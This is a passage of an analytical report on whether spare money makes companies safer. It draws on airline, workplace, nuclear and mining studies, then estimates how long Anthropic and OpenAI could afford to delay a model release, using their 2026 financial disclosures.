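Some companies cut corners because they are about to miss a target, even if they are in no danger of running out of money. Madsen (2013) studied 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found that accidents were most likely when profits were close to the airline's goal. The likelihood of an accident fell by 7% for every 10% that profits were above or below the goal, according to BYU, where Madsen worked. Airlines were safest when they were doing much better or much worse than in their recent past.

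This is hard to reconcile with a simple reading of Rose, because an airline with terrible profits should be among the most dangerous in her model but among the safest in Madsen's. One explanation is that managers who are slightly short of a goal can reach it by postponing some maintenance or training, while managers who are far short would gain nothing by doing so. Madsen inferred the goals from airlines' past performance, so his result is less reliable if managers were aiming at something else.

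Listed companies have a more visible target, the quarterly profit that analysts forecast. Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, compared companies that met the forecast exactly or beat it by no more than two cents a share with companies that missed it or beat it by more. Many companies in the first group had managers who strained to meet the forecast. The sample covered 868 companies between 2002 and 2011, and injury rates were 5% to 15% higher in the first group, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings*. About one employee in 24 had a recorded injury in that group, compared with one in 27 in the other companies.

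Higher workloads and unusual cuts in discretionary spending were both associated with the extra injuries. The study's main weakness is that Caskey and Ozel had to infer safety spending from broader spending, because companies don't publish what they spend on safety. They also could not observe pressure directly, and some companies in the strained group probably met the forecast without trying. In their summary, *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017), they suggest that managers may not realise that pushing for more output causes injuries.

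The effect was weaker where unions or insurance costs gave companies more reason to prevent injuries. Among the companies under pressure, injury rates were more than 6% lower at workplaces with a large union presence, and 4.8% lower in states where insurance against injury claims cost more. UCLA Anderson Review also describes a 2020 study in which workplaces became safer in the two years after private equity firms bought the companies that ran them and took those companies off the stock market. Such buyouts usually add debt, so safety should have got worse if debt alone drove injuries. No longer having to meet quarterly forecasts may have mattered more, or the new owners may have wanted a good safety record before selling the companies again.

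### Nuclear plants under profit-seeking owners

Catherine Hausman's *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014) is the best-known evidence that pressure to make money need not harm safety. When American states opened their electricity markets to competition, utilities with regulated prices sold about half of the country's reactors to companies that charged market prices. Hausman compared changes at the sold reactors with changes at the others over the same years, using measures such as unplanned shutdowns, fires and workers' exposure to radiation. Safety improved after the sales, although some policymakers had feared that the new owners would neglect it, and the plants also produced more electricity.

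The likely reason is that a reactor earns nothing while shut down. When prices were regulated, a utility could often recover its costs from customers, but the new owners lost money whenever a fault stopped the plant. The maintenance that kept a reactor running also made it safer. Many buyers already operated several reactors, so better management could also explain some of the improvement.

Hausman's study doesn't test financial slack directly, because selling a plant changes its managers and their incentives as well as its finances. The study also can't show whether the risk of a meltdown changed, because meltdowns are too rare to appear in the data. An owner could prevent the small faults that interrupt electricity sales and still neglect the risk of an accident that would probably never happen while it owned the plant. Inspectors and financial rules also limit how far any owner of a nuclear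 plant can cut spending.

### Mines when business is good

Prosperity can make safety more expensive. Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, explain why with a model of a firm that chooses its output and safety equipment to maximise

Profit = p × q − κ × A − R × E

Here p is the price of the product, q the quantity produced, κ the firm's cost per accident, A the number of accidents, R the financing cost per unit of safety equipment, and E the amount of that equipment. Accidents become more frequent as output rises. Equipment and training both reduce them, but training takes workers away from production.

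A higher price therefore has two opposing effects. The firm gives up more revenue for each hour of training, so it trains less and produces more, which causes accidents. It can also finance equipment more easily, which prevents accidents. Either effect could be larger. A cash gift that leaves the price unchanged has only the second effect, so in this model it always makes the firm safer.

Charles and colleagues tested the model on American metal mines from 1983 to 2015, combining their quarterly injury reports with the world prices of 16 metals. No single American mine can move a world price, so the researchers could treat price changes as independent of what any one mine did. When the price of a mine's metal rose by 1%, its injury rate rose by 0.15% in the next quarter. Inspectors also found 0.13% more breaches of safety rules, including more that they blamed on serious negligence by the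 operator. Inexperienced new workers accounted for only part of the increase in injuries, because injuries also rose among workers who had been at the mine more than six months.

To isolate the effect of money, the researchers looked at mines whose parent company also mined a different metal. If silver becomes more expensive, the parent has more cash to give its gold mine, but the value of an hour's work in the gold mine stays the same. A 1% rise in the prices of the sister mines' metals reduced injuries by 0.02%. In the same group of mines, a 1% rise in the price of a mine's own metal increased injuries by 0.12%. The two figures can't be compared dollar for dollar, because the researchers could not see how much cash the parent passed on, but they suggest that spare money improves safety and that strong demand can outweigh the benefit.

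A 1% increase in the price of a mine's output raised injuries by 0.16% at mines that belonged to a group, which had the best access to money, and by 0.07% at mines that stood alone. The difference narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance. The researchers' explanation is that higher prices let lone mines buy safety equipment they had been putting off, while mines in a group could already afford it.

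### Whether slack causes safety or only accompanies it

Good managers might produce both healthy profits and a safe workplace, in which case giving a badly run company more money would not make it safer. Concordia University's *Air accidents are more common among unprofitable and poorly managed airlines* (2024) links accidents to both low profits and poor management. Rose's comparison of each airline with itself partly addresses this problem, because an airline that is always badly managed would be badly managed in both good and bad years. The comparison can't rule out the possibility that a new chief executive improved profits and safety at the same time.

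Accidents could also cause financial strain, because they cost money. Rose reduced this problem by using the previous year's finances, as did Cohn and Wardlaw. Cohn and Wardlaw also checked whether injuries predicted a company's later debts, as they should if injuries were causing the debts, and found that they did not.

Something else may also cause both the danger and the financial strain. Heavy machinery injures people and is good security for loans, so dangerous factories may borrow more. Fast growth uses up cash and brings in inexperienced workers. Comparing the same factory at different times accounts for its machinery, but not for a sudden burst of growth.

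The best evidence for a causal effect therefore comes from events outside a company's control, such as the tax cut, the credit freeze and changes in the prices of metals mined elsewhere in the same group. In each case, gaining cash was associated with fewer injuries, or losing it with more. Stamolampros offers some evidence that managers' decisions were responsible. In his data, airlines broke more workplace safety rules when fuel was expensive, and those breaches helped to explain accidents, whereas staff satisfaction did not. But he had only 80 months of data on satisfaction, compared with 286 on breaches, so he was less likely to detect an effect of satisfaction.

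A sudden loss of cash probably makes companies somewhat less safe. The claim that companies with large reserves are safer than those with moderate reserves has much less support, but it matters more for interpreting delay capacity. A reserve could still help indirectly by absorbing a sudden loss before managers have to make cuts.

### Whether a company can have too much slack

Nitin Nohria and Ranjay Gulati studied 264 departments of two multinational companies for *Is Slack Good or Bad for Innovation?* (1996). They asked managers how much output would suffer if their department lost 10% of its staff time or budget, and counted a department as having a lot of slack if its output would barely fall. Departments with a moderate amount of slack were the most innovative. Those with too little lacked the time or money to experiment, and those with too much let bad experiments continue.

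Safety could follow the same curve. A rich company can pay for careful testing, but it can also start risky projects that a poorer one would have to refuse, and its managers may have less need to listen to critics. None of the accident studies tests this properly. Rose's study and Cohn and Wardlaw's study both assumed that each extra unit of profit or debt had the same proportional or absolute effect on safety, which could hide a curve. Madsen found a curve, but with the worst safety in the middle. He measured distance from a profit goal rather than the amount of slack, so his result could be true even if moderate slack were the safest.

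### What carries over to AI developers

The results probably apply best to a developer's routine safety work. Cohn and Wardlaw argue that companies under financial strain find safety spending easy to cut because its benefits are slow to appear and hard to measure. The same is true of an extra week of testing or a larger team looking for faults in a model, and few people outside the company would notice if either were cut. Holding back a flagship model is a rarer and more visible decision, and nothing in the data on factories or airlines closely resembles it.

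Targets also matter for AI developers. Now that Anthropic is a listed company, its managers have analysts' forecasts to meet. A developer with $100 billion in the bank could still be tempted to release a model early to avoid narrowly missing a forecast. Delay capacity would not measure that temptation, so anyone using it should also look at what the developer has promised investors for the next few quarters.

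Nobody can yet repeat these studies for AI. Rose had 726 yearly observations of airlines, covering almost 1,000 accidents, and still struggled to separate the results for large airlines from those for small ones. Observing five frontier developers for five years would give 25 yearly observations and perhaps no accident of the kind that matters most. Researchers could count smaller incidents instead, but they would face Rose's reporting problem, because a developer that monitors its models closely will find more incidents than one that does not.

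The harm from AI may also fall on different people. Employers pay for many workplace injuries through higher wages, insurance and lost work, which gives them a reason to spend spare money on safety. Cohn and Wardlaw found that a one standard deviation rise in injuries was associated with a 6% fall in a company's value. If an AI model helped someone make a biological weapon, most of the victims would have no connection with the developer. This corresponds to a low κ in the mining model, where a firm that bore none of the cost of accidents would buy no safety equipment, however cheaply it could borrow.

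Pollution is a closer comparison for AI because it also harms outsiders. In a 2022 study described in UCLA Anderson Review, American companies in danger of missing profit forecasts released 15% more toxic substances than companies under less pressure. So strain can increase harm to outsiders as well as to employees. But a company without strain wouldn't necessarily volunteer to reduce pollution to the level its neighbours wanted.

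AI developers also have an unusually attractive alternative to spending spare money on safety. They can use it to build a more capable and possibly more dangerous model, whereas a mine can use it to dig faster. Strong demand further discourages spending on safety, as it did in the mines, because a developer loses sales when it moves chips from customers to safety research. Slack is more likely to improve safety if the developer has set aside some money or computing power for safety before a profitable use for it appears.

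## Anthropic's finances at its stock market listing

Anthropic is the first stand-alone frontier developer to publish full accounts, which make it possible to calculate delay capacity for a real company. It filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026, and a week later Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) added results for July to September. Its shares began trading on 19 November. After the listing, Anthropic had roughly $248 billion in cash and short-term investments. If its revenue stopped growing and it immediately had to pay the higher computing bills that its contracts set for late 2027 onwards, it could finance a delay of about three years.

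### Revenue, costs and cash

Anthropic took in $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about twelve times as much as a year earlier, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Quarterly revenue growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Mowshowitz connects the slowdown to a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly with rivals', and mentions claims that customers use less AI in summer. If he is right about the models, falling behind can slow a developer's sales growth within a single quarter, so a long delay might also hurt sales.

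Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. The loss had two main causes, according to the amendment quoted by Rijo. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on computing capacity rented at short notice, which costs much more than capacity ordered years ahead, and it recorded $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches donations to charity. Without the donation charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion that quarter.

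The short-term rentals were about half of the quarter's $9.9 billion computing bill. They hurt profit, but they are better for financial slack than you would expect from their price, because Anthropic can let them lapse much sooner than a ten-year contract. However, it would then have to serve fewer customers or do less research.

On 30 September Anthropic had $95.6 billion in cash and $36.3 billion in short-term investments, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026). The total of $131.9 billion was almost the same as the $131.7 billion it held three months earlier, and the capital it had raised since its founding was unchanged at $141.1 billion. Anthropic therefore burned almost no cash during a quarter of very fast growth. However, this is only one quarter, and the timing of large bills can move the balance by billions.

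Some reports give a much lower figure for the company's reserves. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's Potential Bond Issues May Be Rated Junk Despite $1.1 Trillion Valuation* puts its cash at around $96 billion, which excludes short-term investments. Anthropic moved about $17 billion from cash into such investments during the quarter, so tracking cash alone would wrongly suggest a large fall in its reserves.

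### Why a rising valuation produced an $80.7 billion loss

Suppose an investor lends a company $1 billion through a convertible note, which the investor can exchange for 100 million shares then worth $10 each. If the share price later reaches $50, the investor can claim shares worth $5 billion. The company then reports a $4 billion loss, even though it hasn't paid anyone. When the investor takes the shares, the debt disappears from the accounts.

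Changes in the value of Anthropic's notes and similar instruments caused paper losses of $1 billion in 2023, $5.4 billion in 2024, $34.3 billion in 2025 and $72.4 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). The 2026 paper loss made up 90% of the half-year loss of $80.7 billion. The operating loss, which comes from running the business, was $693 million, or less than 1%.

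The nine-month accounts follow the same pattern. CNN Chile reports a net loss of $104.0 billion, of which $94.3 billion came from revaluation. Another $10.4 billion came mostly from recording the assets and liabilities in Anthropic's financing deals with its partners. The operating loss was only $1.3 billion.

The net loss is a poor guide to slack because it can grow as slack increases. When Anthropic's valuation rises, the company can raise more money by selling shares, but it reports a bigger loss on its notes. If the valuation halved, the company would report a gain on any notes still outstanding, even as investors became harder to find. The notes' real cost falls on the other shareholders, whose stakes shrink when lenders convert the notes into shares. Mowshowitz suggests treating the notes as already converted and counting the extra shares when valuing the company.

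Anthropic's remaining debt at the end of September was $6.2 billion of convertible notes held by Amazon. Amazon would have little reason to ask for cash while the shares it could convert the notes into are worth more.

### Why the published commitment totals differ

Between late September and mid-November, newspapers reported Anthropic's future spending on computing as $518 billion, over $600 billion, $807 billion and about $900 billion. The totals differ partly because they include different things and partly because Anthropic kept signing contracts.

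The lowest figure comes from Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026), which described an early, confidential version of the prospectus. The next figure comes from a later draft that The Wall Street Journal saw. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast* (2026), that draft listed more than $600 billion in commitments, and Anthropic was negotiating another $150 billion.

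Anthropic's public prospectus left blank the total cost of its contracts with suppliers, so journalists added up the individual contracts. The New York Times arrived at a total of up to $807 billion, according to *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026). Some of those contracts can be cancelled, and the cost of others depends on how much capacity the supplier delivers (The Indian Express, *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*, 2026). Anthropic published its own total a week later and raised it slightly on 10 November (Observer, *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey*, 2026).

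| When published | Total | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 29 September | At least $518bn | Planned spending over about ten years, from an early draft |
| Before the public filing | Over $600bn | Cloud and computing commitments in a later draft |
| 26–27 October | Up to $807bn | Journalists' sum of the contracts in the public prospectus, at their maximum value |
| 2 November | $895.4bn | Anthropic's own total of purchase commitments and leases, including those signed after 30 September |
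| 10 November | $900.9bn | The same, updated |

New contracts account for most of the increase. On 30 June, Anthropic expected to pay $321.4 billion under leases that had not yet begun and $265.6 billion in other fixed or guaranteed minimum payments, a total of $587 billion. It then signed or amended agreements worth about $245 billion more, according to Mint's *Anthropic has more cash than Nvidia and Apple combined*. That brought the total to about $832 billion, and further contracts probably account for much of the rest of the increase. Anthropic's commitment to Google's cloud service alone rose from $114.5 billion in the October prospectus to $121.3 billion in the November amendment.

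### Fixed and conditional payments

Anthropic has not published how much of the $900.9 billion it could avoid paying. The best clue is Reuters' report that Anthropic could not avoid paying about 80% of the $518 billion. Applying the same share to the latest total gives about $720 billion, but this is a rough estimate because the newer contracts may have different terms.

Anthropic has agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by 2036. Its lease with SpaceXAI could cost up to $120.5 billion through 2029, but Anthropic can cancel it from 2027 with 90 days' notice. It is unclear whether Anthropic's own total includes the whole lease or only the part it cannot cancel.

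Under many leases, the date Anthropic starts paying also depends on when the supplier delivers. Mint reports that Anthropic usually buys computing power 12 to 18 months in advance and records the expense only when the capacity becomes available. If a data centre opens six months late, the rent generally starts late too. This protects Anthropic from paying for unfinished data centres, but it doesn't help when Anthropic delays a new model for safety reasons, because the chips still arrive on time and the rent is still due.

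The payment dates matter more for delay capacity than the total. CNN Chile reports that $69.8 billion of the $895.4 billion falls due in the year to September 2027, and $447.5 billion by the end of 2030. The remaining payments run to 2045.

| Period | Amount due | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $69.8bn | $70bn |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $377.7bn | $116bn |
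| 2031 to 2045 | $447.9bn | $30bn |

The most expensive years are therefore the three after next year, when the average annual bill is two-thirds higher than next year's. The low average after 2030 is misleading because Anthropic will presumably order more capacity for those years long before they arrive. Next year's bill of $69.8 billion is already well above the company's recent spending, which ran at an annual rate of about $39 billion in the third quarter.

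### What the listing added

In its closing announcement, Anthropic (2026) reported gross proceeds of $91.6 billion from its public offering, in which it sold 1.1 billion new shares at $83 each. It raised another $26.0 billion by selling non-voting shares privately to seven technology companies. The co-founders received about $2 billion from selling their own shares.

When the shares were priced, newspapers reported a total of $107.3 billion (for example, Mascarenhas and Lipschultz, *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut*). The banks that managed the sale then used their option to buy 147 million more shares, which added $12.2 billion and brought the final total to $119.5 billion. Both totals include the founders' shares.

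Anthropic received $117.6 billion before fees. Observer reports that the company expected $84.6 billion after fees if it sold the number of shares first planned at $74 each, which implies fees of about 1.2% of the public offering. At that rate, Anthropic kept about $116.5 billion from the final sale. Adding this to its September balance gives $248.4 billion.

The seven private buyers were AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and the chipmaker TSMC. Most of them supply Anthropic or make parts for its suppliers, so some of their money will return to them as payment for chips and computing. Anthropic can spend this cash as freely as any other, but in an emergency it might have to ask for money from companies already worried about its unpaid bills.

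Anthropic can also borrow from a group of banks through a five-year, $15 billion credit line, which it enlarged from about $3 billion in September, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic mum on investment grade as it warns of more debt* (2026). It has the option to borrow up to another $77 billion from Amazon, Broadcom and Google through new convertible notes. The credit line fits the definition of liquid funds if Anthropic can meet its conditions. It is less clear that the notes do, because part of the money is apparently meant for renting Broadcom's chips, so the calculation below leaves them out.

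### Delay capacity in three scenarios

The first scenario uses the commitments due next year. The second uses the higher average bill from October 2027 to the end of 2030, as if it took effect immediately. The third adds a fall in revenue to each of the first two. All three use the following figures.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Cash and short-term investments | $131.9bn | Balance on 30 September, assumed not to have changed before the listing |
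| Proceeds of the listing and private sale | $116.5bn | After estimated fees |
| Credit line | $15bn | Assumes that Anthropic has not used it and could draw all of it |
| Minimum balance | Three months of costs | $24.6bn with next year's bill, $36.0bn with the higher one |
| Revenue before any fall | $5.65bn a month | Third-quarter average, with no further growth |
| Computing, next year | $5.9bn a month | The updated figure of $70.7bn, spread evenly |
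| Computing, higher bill | $9.7bn a month | $377.7bn over 39 months |
| All other payments | $2.3bn a month | Third-quarter revenue left after computing, since the cash balance barely moved |

The calculation also assumes that Anthropic does not cut costs, cancel or resell computing capacity, sign new contracts or sell more shares. It treats committed payments as the company's whole computing bill.

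| Scenario | Monthly costs | Monthly revenue | Monthly burn | Delay capacity before the listing | Delay capacity after the listing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next year's commitments | $8.2bn | $5.7bn | $2.5bn | 48 months | 94 months |
| Higher bill | $12.0bn | $5.7bn | $6.3bn | 18 months | 36 months |
| Next year's commitments, revenue down 25% | $8.2bn | $4.2bn | $4.0bn | 31 months | 60 months |
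| Higher bill, revenue down 25% | $12.0bn | $4.2bn | $7.7bn | 14 months | 29 months |
| Higher bill, revenue down 50% | $12.0bn | $2.8bn | $9.2bn | 12 months | 25 months |

The 94-month figure should not be taken literally, because it is based on next year's computing bill, which applies for only a year. If Anthropic pays $5.9 billion a month for computing in the first twelve months and $9.7 billion a month after that, it could finance a delay of 43 months with level revenue, or 35 months if revenue fell by a quarter. The listing roughly doubled the length of delay Anthropic could finance in every scenario.

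A 25% fall in revenue is a demanding but realistic test. Muppidi and Hirsch note that five unnamed customers provided roughly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so losing all five would cut revenue by about that much. A reverse stress test calculates how far revenue would have to fall to exhaust Anthropic's spare funds. With the higher bill and a two-year delay, the threshold is a 56% fall. Before the listing, it was 51% for a one-year delay.

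Assuming level revenue is harsh when Anthropic's revenue has just grown by 47% in a quarter. To cover the higher bill without burning cash, the company would need $12.0 billion of revenue a month, about 2.1 times its third-quarter rate. It would reach that in two quarters if growth continued at 47%, or in about two years if growth slowed to 10% a quarter. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) argues that annual revenue must reach hundreds of billions of dollars for Anthropic to recoup its spending. That is more than the $144 billion a year implied here, but other costs will also rise as the company grows, and it will probably order more computing.

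The other assumptions matter less, except the one about the cancellable SpaceXAI lease. If Anthropic left the lease out of the $70.7 billion due next year, adding the full $3.1 billion a month would cut delay capacity in the first scenario from 94 months to 41. In the second scenario, raising the minimum balance from three months of costs to six shortens the delay by about six months, and losing the credit line shortens it by about two. Borrowing the full $77 billion through convertible notes would lengthen it by a year.

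These are long periods compared with the safety delays that developers have considered. Even with the higher bill and a 25% fall in revenue, a six-week delay would use up about $11 billion, or 4% of Anthropic's liquid funds. Anthropic would have burned most of that money anyway in this scenario, because its costs exceed its revenue even before the delay.

By these estimates, Anthropic would have less financial slack for a delay that started later. By 2028, it may have spent much of the $248 billion on the computing it has ordered. If revenue stayed level until October 2027, the company would start the more expensive period with about $30 billion less. If it also added $50 billion a year of new contracts during that period, its delay capacity from October 2027 would be about 17 months instead of 36. Rapid growth would prevent this, but a safety delay would then put more revenue at risk.

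### How much the valuation matters

Investors' estimates of Anthropic's value changed by almost a trillion dollars in two months. In late September, Reuters reported that the listing could value the company at more than $2 trillion. According to Mascarenhas and Lipschultz, some people on Wall Street suggested $1.1 trillion during a drop in technology shares. Anthropic first offered its shares at $70 to $78, then sold them at $83.

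The shares reached $111.50 on their first day of trading and closed at $88.91 on the second, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s $900 billion AI spending plan raises junk bond fears* (2026). By 24 November they had fallen to $81.90, slightly below the offer price.

Published valuations are hard to compare because some count only existing shares, while others use the fully diluted count, which adds shares that employees and lenders could claim later. At $78 a share, Observer valued Anthropic at $1.02 trillion based on existing shares, while Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* (2026) gave a fully diluted value of $1.41 trillion. The $83 offer price corresponds to a fully diluted value of about $1.5 trillion.

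| Date or event | Share price | Approximate value, all shares counted |
|---|---|---|
| Late September discussions | None | Over $2tn |
| Price range on 10 November | $70–78 | $1.26tn–$1.41tn |
| Offer price | $83 | $1.5tn |
| First-day high, 19 November | $111.50 | $2.0tn |
| Second-day close, 20 November | $88.91 | $1.6tn |
| 24 November | $81.90 | $1.5tn |

Scripps News reported that Anthropic's market value fell from $2 trillion on the first day to $1.3 trillion at the end of the month, but this comparison may mix the two counts. The share price fell by 27% between its first-day high and 24 November.

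The valuation mattered mainly because it determined how much the listing raised. At a $2 trillion valuation, the same number of shares in the public offering would have raised about $31 billion more. At $1.1 trillion, if that estimate counted all shares, they would have raised about $24 billion less. In the second scenario, delay capacity would have been 41 months at the high valuation and 32 months at the low one, compared with 36 at the actual price.

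If Anthropic sold another 5% of its shares at the 24 November price, less the 35% discount suggested earlier for strained markets, it would raise about $48 billion. That would last nearly eight more months in the second scenario. It would also be one of the largest share sales ever, attempted when investors were already worried.

### The credit rating

Kroll Bond Rating Agency (KBRA) rated Anthropic BB+ in June 2026, but the rating became public only in October, when the Financial Times obtained documents about it. *Anthropic信用评级曝光* (许, 2026) reports that KBRA had only Anthropic's revenue, adjusted operating income and second-quarter forecasts, not its free cash flow. Its analysts therefore used a risk score instead of a full financial model.

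KBRA issued the rating for about $4.4 billion of junior debt in the $35 billion chip deal that Broadcom partly guarantees. Repayment of the junior debt depended on Anthropic's own ability to pay, and it yielded about 8.5%, compared with 5.75% for the guaranteed debt.

Sources disagree on KBRA's outlook, its view of where the rating is heading. 许 describes it as stable, while CoinGape's *Anthropic Secures BB+ Credit Rating* calls it positive. A later CoinGape report, *Blackstone Warns Anthropic Could Receive High Junk Credit Rating Following IPO*, also gives a positive outlook for the junior debt in a second, $63 billion chip deal, which another agency, Morningstar DBRS, rated BB. KBRA may have become more optimistic between the two deals, or one of the reports may be wrong.

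The three largest rating agencies, Moody's, S&P and Fitch, had not published ratings for Anthropic by the time it listed. Bond investors expected them to also rate it in the BB range. Tony Trzcinka, a portfolio manager quoted in The Business Times, said the company had "very strong liquidity and extraordinary future obligations". He thought its present debts would justify an investment-grade rating, but that the agencies would also consider its spending commitments, short history and financial ties to its suppliers.

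A BB+ rating is consistent with a delay capacity of several years, because the agencies judge whether Anthropic will pay bills that run into the 2030s and 2040s. That depends on revenue it has not yet earned as well as the money it already has. KBRA also issued its rating without the full accounts and before the listing added $116.5 billion.

The rating affects how easily Anthropic could replace money it spent during a delay. NDTV Profit puts the American market for investment-grade company bonds at $8.6 trillion and the market for lower-rated ones at $1.7 trillion, and many insurers and pension funds may not buy lower-rated bonds. Borrowing has already become more expensive for Anthropic. The junior debt in the second chip deal yields more than 10%, up from 8.5% in June. Blackstone, which put $9 billion into it, told investors to expect a BB rating after the listing.

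## OpenAI's finances as known from leaks and investor documents

OpenAI is private and doesn't publish full accounts, so outsiders must estimate its financial slack from announcements, its investors' filings and leaks. These suggest that it will have about $137 billion of liquid funds at the start of 2027. If its revenue then stopped growing, it could finance a delay of 13 to 44 months. The range is wide mainly because OpenAI has not disclosed how much of its planned 2027 spending it could still avoid.

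### How far to trust each figure

The most reliable figures come from OpenAI itself or from companies that invest in it, especially when they appear in securities filings. Investor documents that reporters later saw are less reliable, because OpenAI prepared them for people whose money it wanted, so their forecasts may be optimistic. Figures from unnamed people are the least reliable, because readers can't judge what those people know or why they are talking.

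OpenAI (2026) announced in March that it had closed a funding round with $122 billion in "committed capital" and had increased its bank credit line to about $4.7 billion, none of which it had used. Both figures come from the company, and committed capital can include money that investors have not yet paid.

OpenAI presented its third-quarter results to investors on 10 November, and an unnamed person then disclosed the revenue figure of $10 billion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). OpenAI declined to comment. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) gives an operating loss of $10.9 billion for the quarter, while other reports put it at about $13.5 billion. Kommersant's *WSJ* reports that the larger figure includes $2.6 billion in share-based pay. Share-based pay uses no cash, so the smaller loss is the better measure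 of financial slack.

OpenAI's cash balance is the most important input for measuring its financial slack, but it has the weakest source. Tom's Hardware France's *OpenAI revoit ses chiffres à la hausse* (2026) reports that OpenAI held more than $100 billion in cash at the end of September, but does not say where the figure comes from. DonanımHaber's *Tahminin yüzde 80 üzerinde* (2026) gives the same amount, probably from the same source, so it adds little confirmation.

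| Figure | Value | Type of source |
|---|---|---|
| March funding round | $122bn | Company statement |
| Credit line | About $4.7bn | Company statement |
| Payments by Amazon and SoftBank in 2026 | $80bn | Investors' own statements and filings |
| Computing and infrastructure, 2026–2030 | $856bn | Investor document seen by the press |
| Cash burn, 2026–2030 | $278bn | Investor document seen by the press |
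| Third-quarter revenue and operating loss | $10bn and $10.9bn | Investor presentation, partly described by unnamed people |
| Cash burn in 2026 and 2027 | $45bn and $40bn | Unnamed people |
| Cash at the end of September | Over $100bn | Press reports without a stated origin |

A rough calculation supports the cash figure. OpenAI began 2026 with about $40 billion, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*. By the end of September it had probably received about $102 billion from its March funding round. If it had burned $30 billion by then, two-thirds of the amount expected for the year, it would have had $112 billion left.

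### Four forecasts of one year's cash burn

OpenAI has repeatedly revised its forecast of its 2026 cash burn, which shows how uncertain its next forecast is. In early 2025 it expected to burn about $8 billion in 2026. By the third quarter of 2025 the forecast was $17 billion. *OpenAI forecasts massive $115 billion cash burn by 2029* (Jacobs, 2025) also reported that figure. The forecast rose to $25 billion in early 2026. In December, unnamed people familiar with the company's finances put the year's burn at $45 billion, according to Reuters' *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026).

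The next table sets these beside the forecasts for other years. The totals up to early 2026 are sums of The Decoder's yearly figures.

| When OpenAI made the forecast | Burn in 2025 | Burn in 2026 | Burn in 2027 | Total, 2026–2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | $7bn | $8bn | $20bn | Surplus of $14bn |
| Third quarter of 2025 | $9bn | $17bn | $35bn | $69bn |
| Early 2026 | $8bn (actual) | $25bn | $57bn | $179bn |
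| May 2026 | – | – | – | $305bn |
| July 2026 | – | – | – | $278bn |
| December 2026 | – | $45bn | $40bn | Not reported |

The expected burn for 2026 is 5.6 times the first forecast, 2.6 times the second and 1.8 times the third. The third miss is the most troubling because OpenAI made that forecast after the year had begun. Its forecast for 2025, made early that year, was much closer, and it burned only about $1 billion more than forecast. Two years are too few to establish a typical error, but they suggest that a forecast for the current year can be nearly right or understate the burn by almost half.

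The error came from higher spending, not weak sales. OpenAI now expects revenue of $35 billion in 2026, up from the $30 billion it forecast early in the year. If revenue is $5 billion higher and burn is $20 billion higher, spending must be about $25 billion higher, at $80 billion instead of $55 billion. OpenAI had a similar problem in 2025, when demand exceeded its expectations and it had to buy expensive computing capacity at short notice.

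OpenAI's forecast cash burn for 2027 has fallen from $57 billion to $40 billion. *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026) reports that the lower forecast assumes revenue will triple to about $105 billion. Together the two figures imply spending of $145 billion. In early 2026 OpenAI expected only $62 billion of revenue in 2027. If it earned that amount and still spent $145 billion, it would burn $83 billion.

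### How the compute plan grew while projected burn fell

In late 2025 OpenAI had deals for $1.4 trillion of computing power over eight years, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI partners amass $100bn debt pile to fund its ambitions* (2025). In February 2026 it told investors it was targeting about $600 billion of spending on computing power by 2030. In a presentation prepared in July for a computing deal, it put the cost of computing power and infrastructure over the same period at $856 billion, according to Stan's *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (2026).

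Because the totals cover different periods, yearly averages are easier to compare. The original deals averaged $175 billion a year, the February target $120 billion if it covered 2026 to 2030, and the July plan $171 billion. By July, OpenAI was planning to spend at almost the same yearly rate as before its apparent retreat. Stan warns that the definitions may differ, since the February target was for compute alone. Internal documents from early 2026 also gave a total of $665 billion for training and running models, which was higher than the public target.

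Between May and July, OpenAI's projected burn for 2026 to 2030 fell from about $305 billion to $278 billion, even though its projected compute bill grew. Stan attributes this to partners financing much of the construction. OpenAI would have to pay for most of a data centre before it opened if it bought one itself, but if a partner borrows the money and builds it, OpenAI pays rent over many years, some of it after 2030. The same computing therefore uses less of OpenAI's cash in the first few years.

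Partner financing can't be the whole explanation, though. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030* gives the other parts of the July forecast:

$840 billion revenue − $856 billion computing − $262 billion other spending = −$278 billion

In this calculation, OpenAI pays the full $856 billion by 2030, including any rent to partners. Someone may have calculated the $262 billion only to make the total add up, in which case it is not evidence of how the costs were counted. If the calculation is right, higher expected revenue or lower other spending must have offset the growth in computing costs.

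The comparison also mixes dates. The compute plan grew between February and July, while the burn forecast fell between May and July, and no compute figure for May is public. Since early 2026, planned compute spending has risen by up to $256 billion and projected burn by $99 billion. Projected burn rose by $126 billion between early 2026 and May, then fell by only about a fifth of that amount by July.

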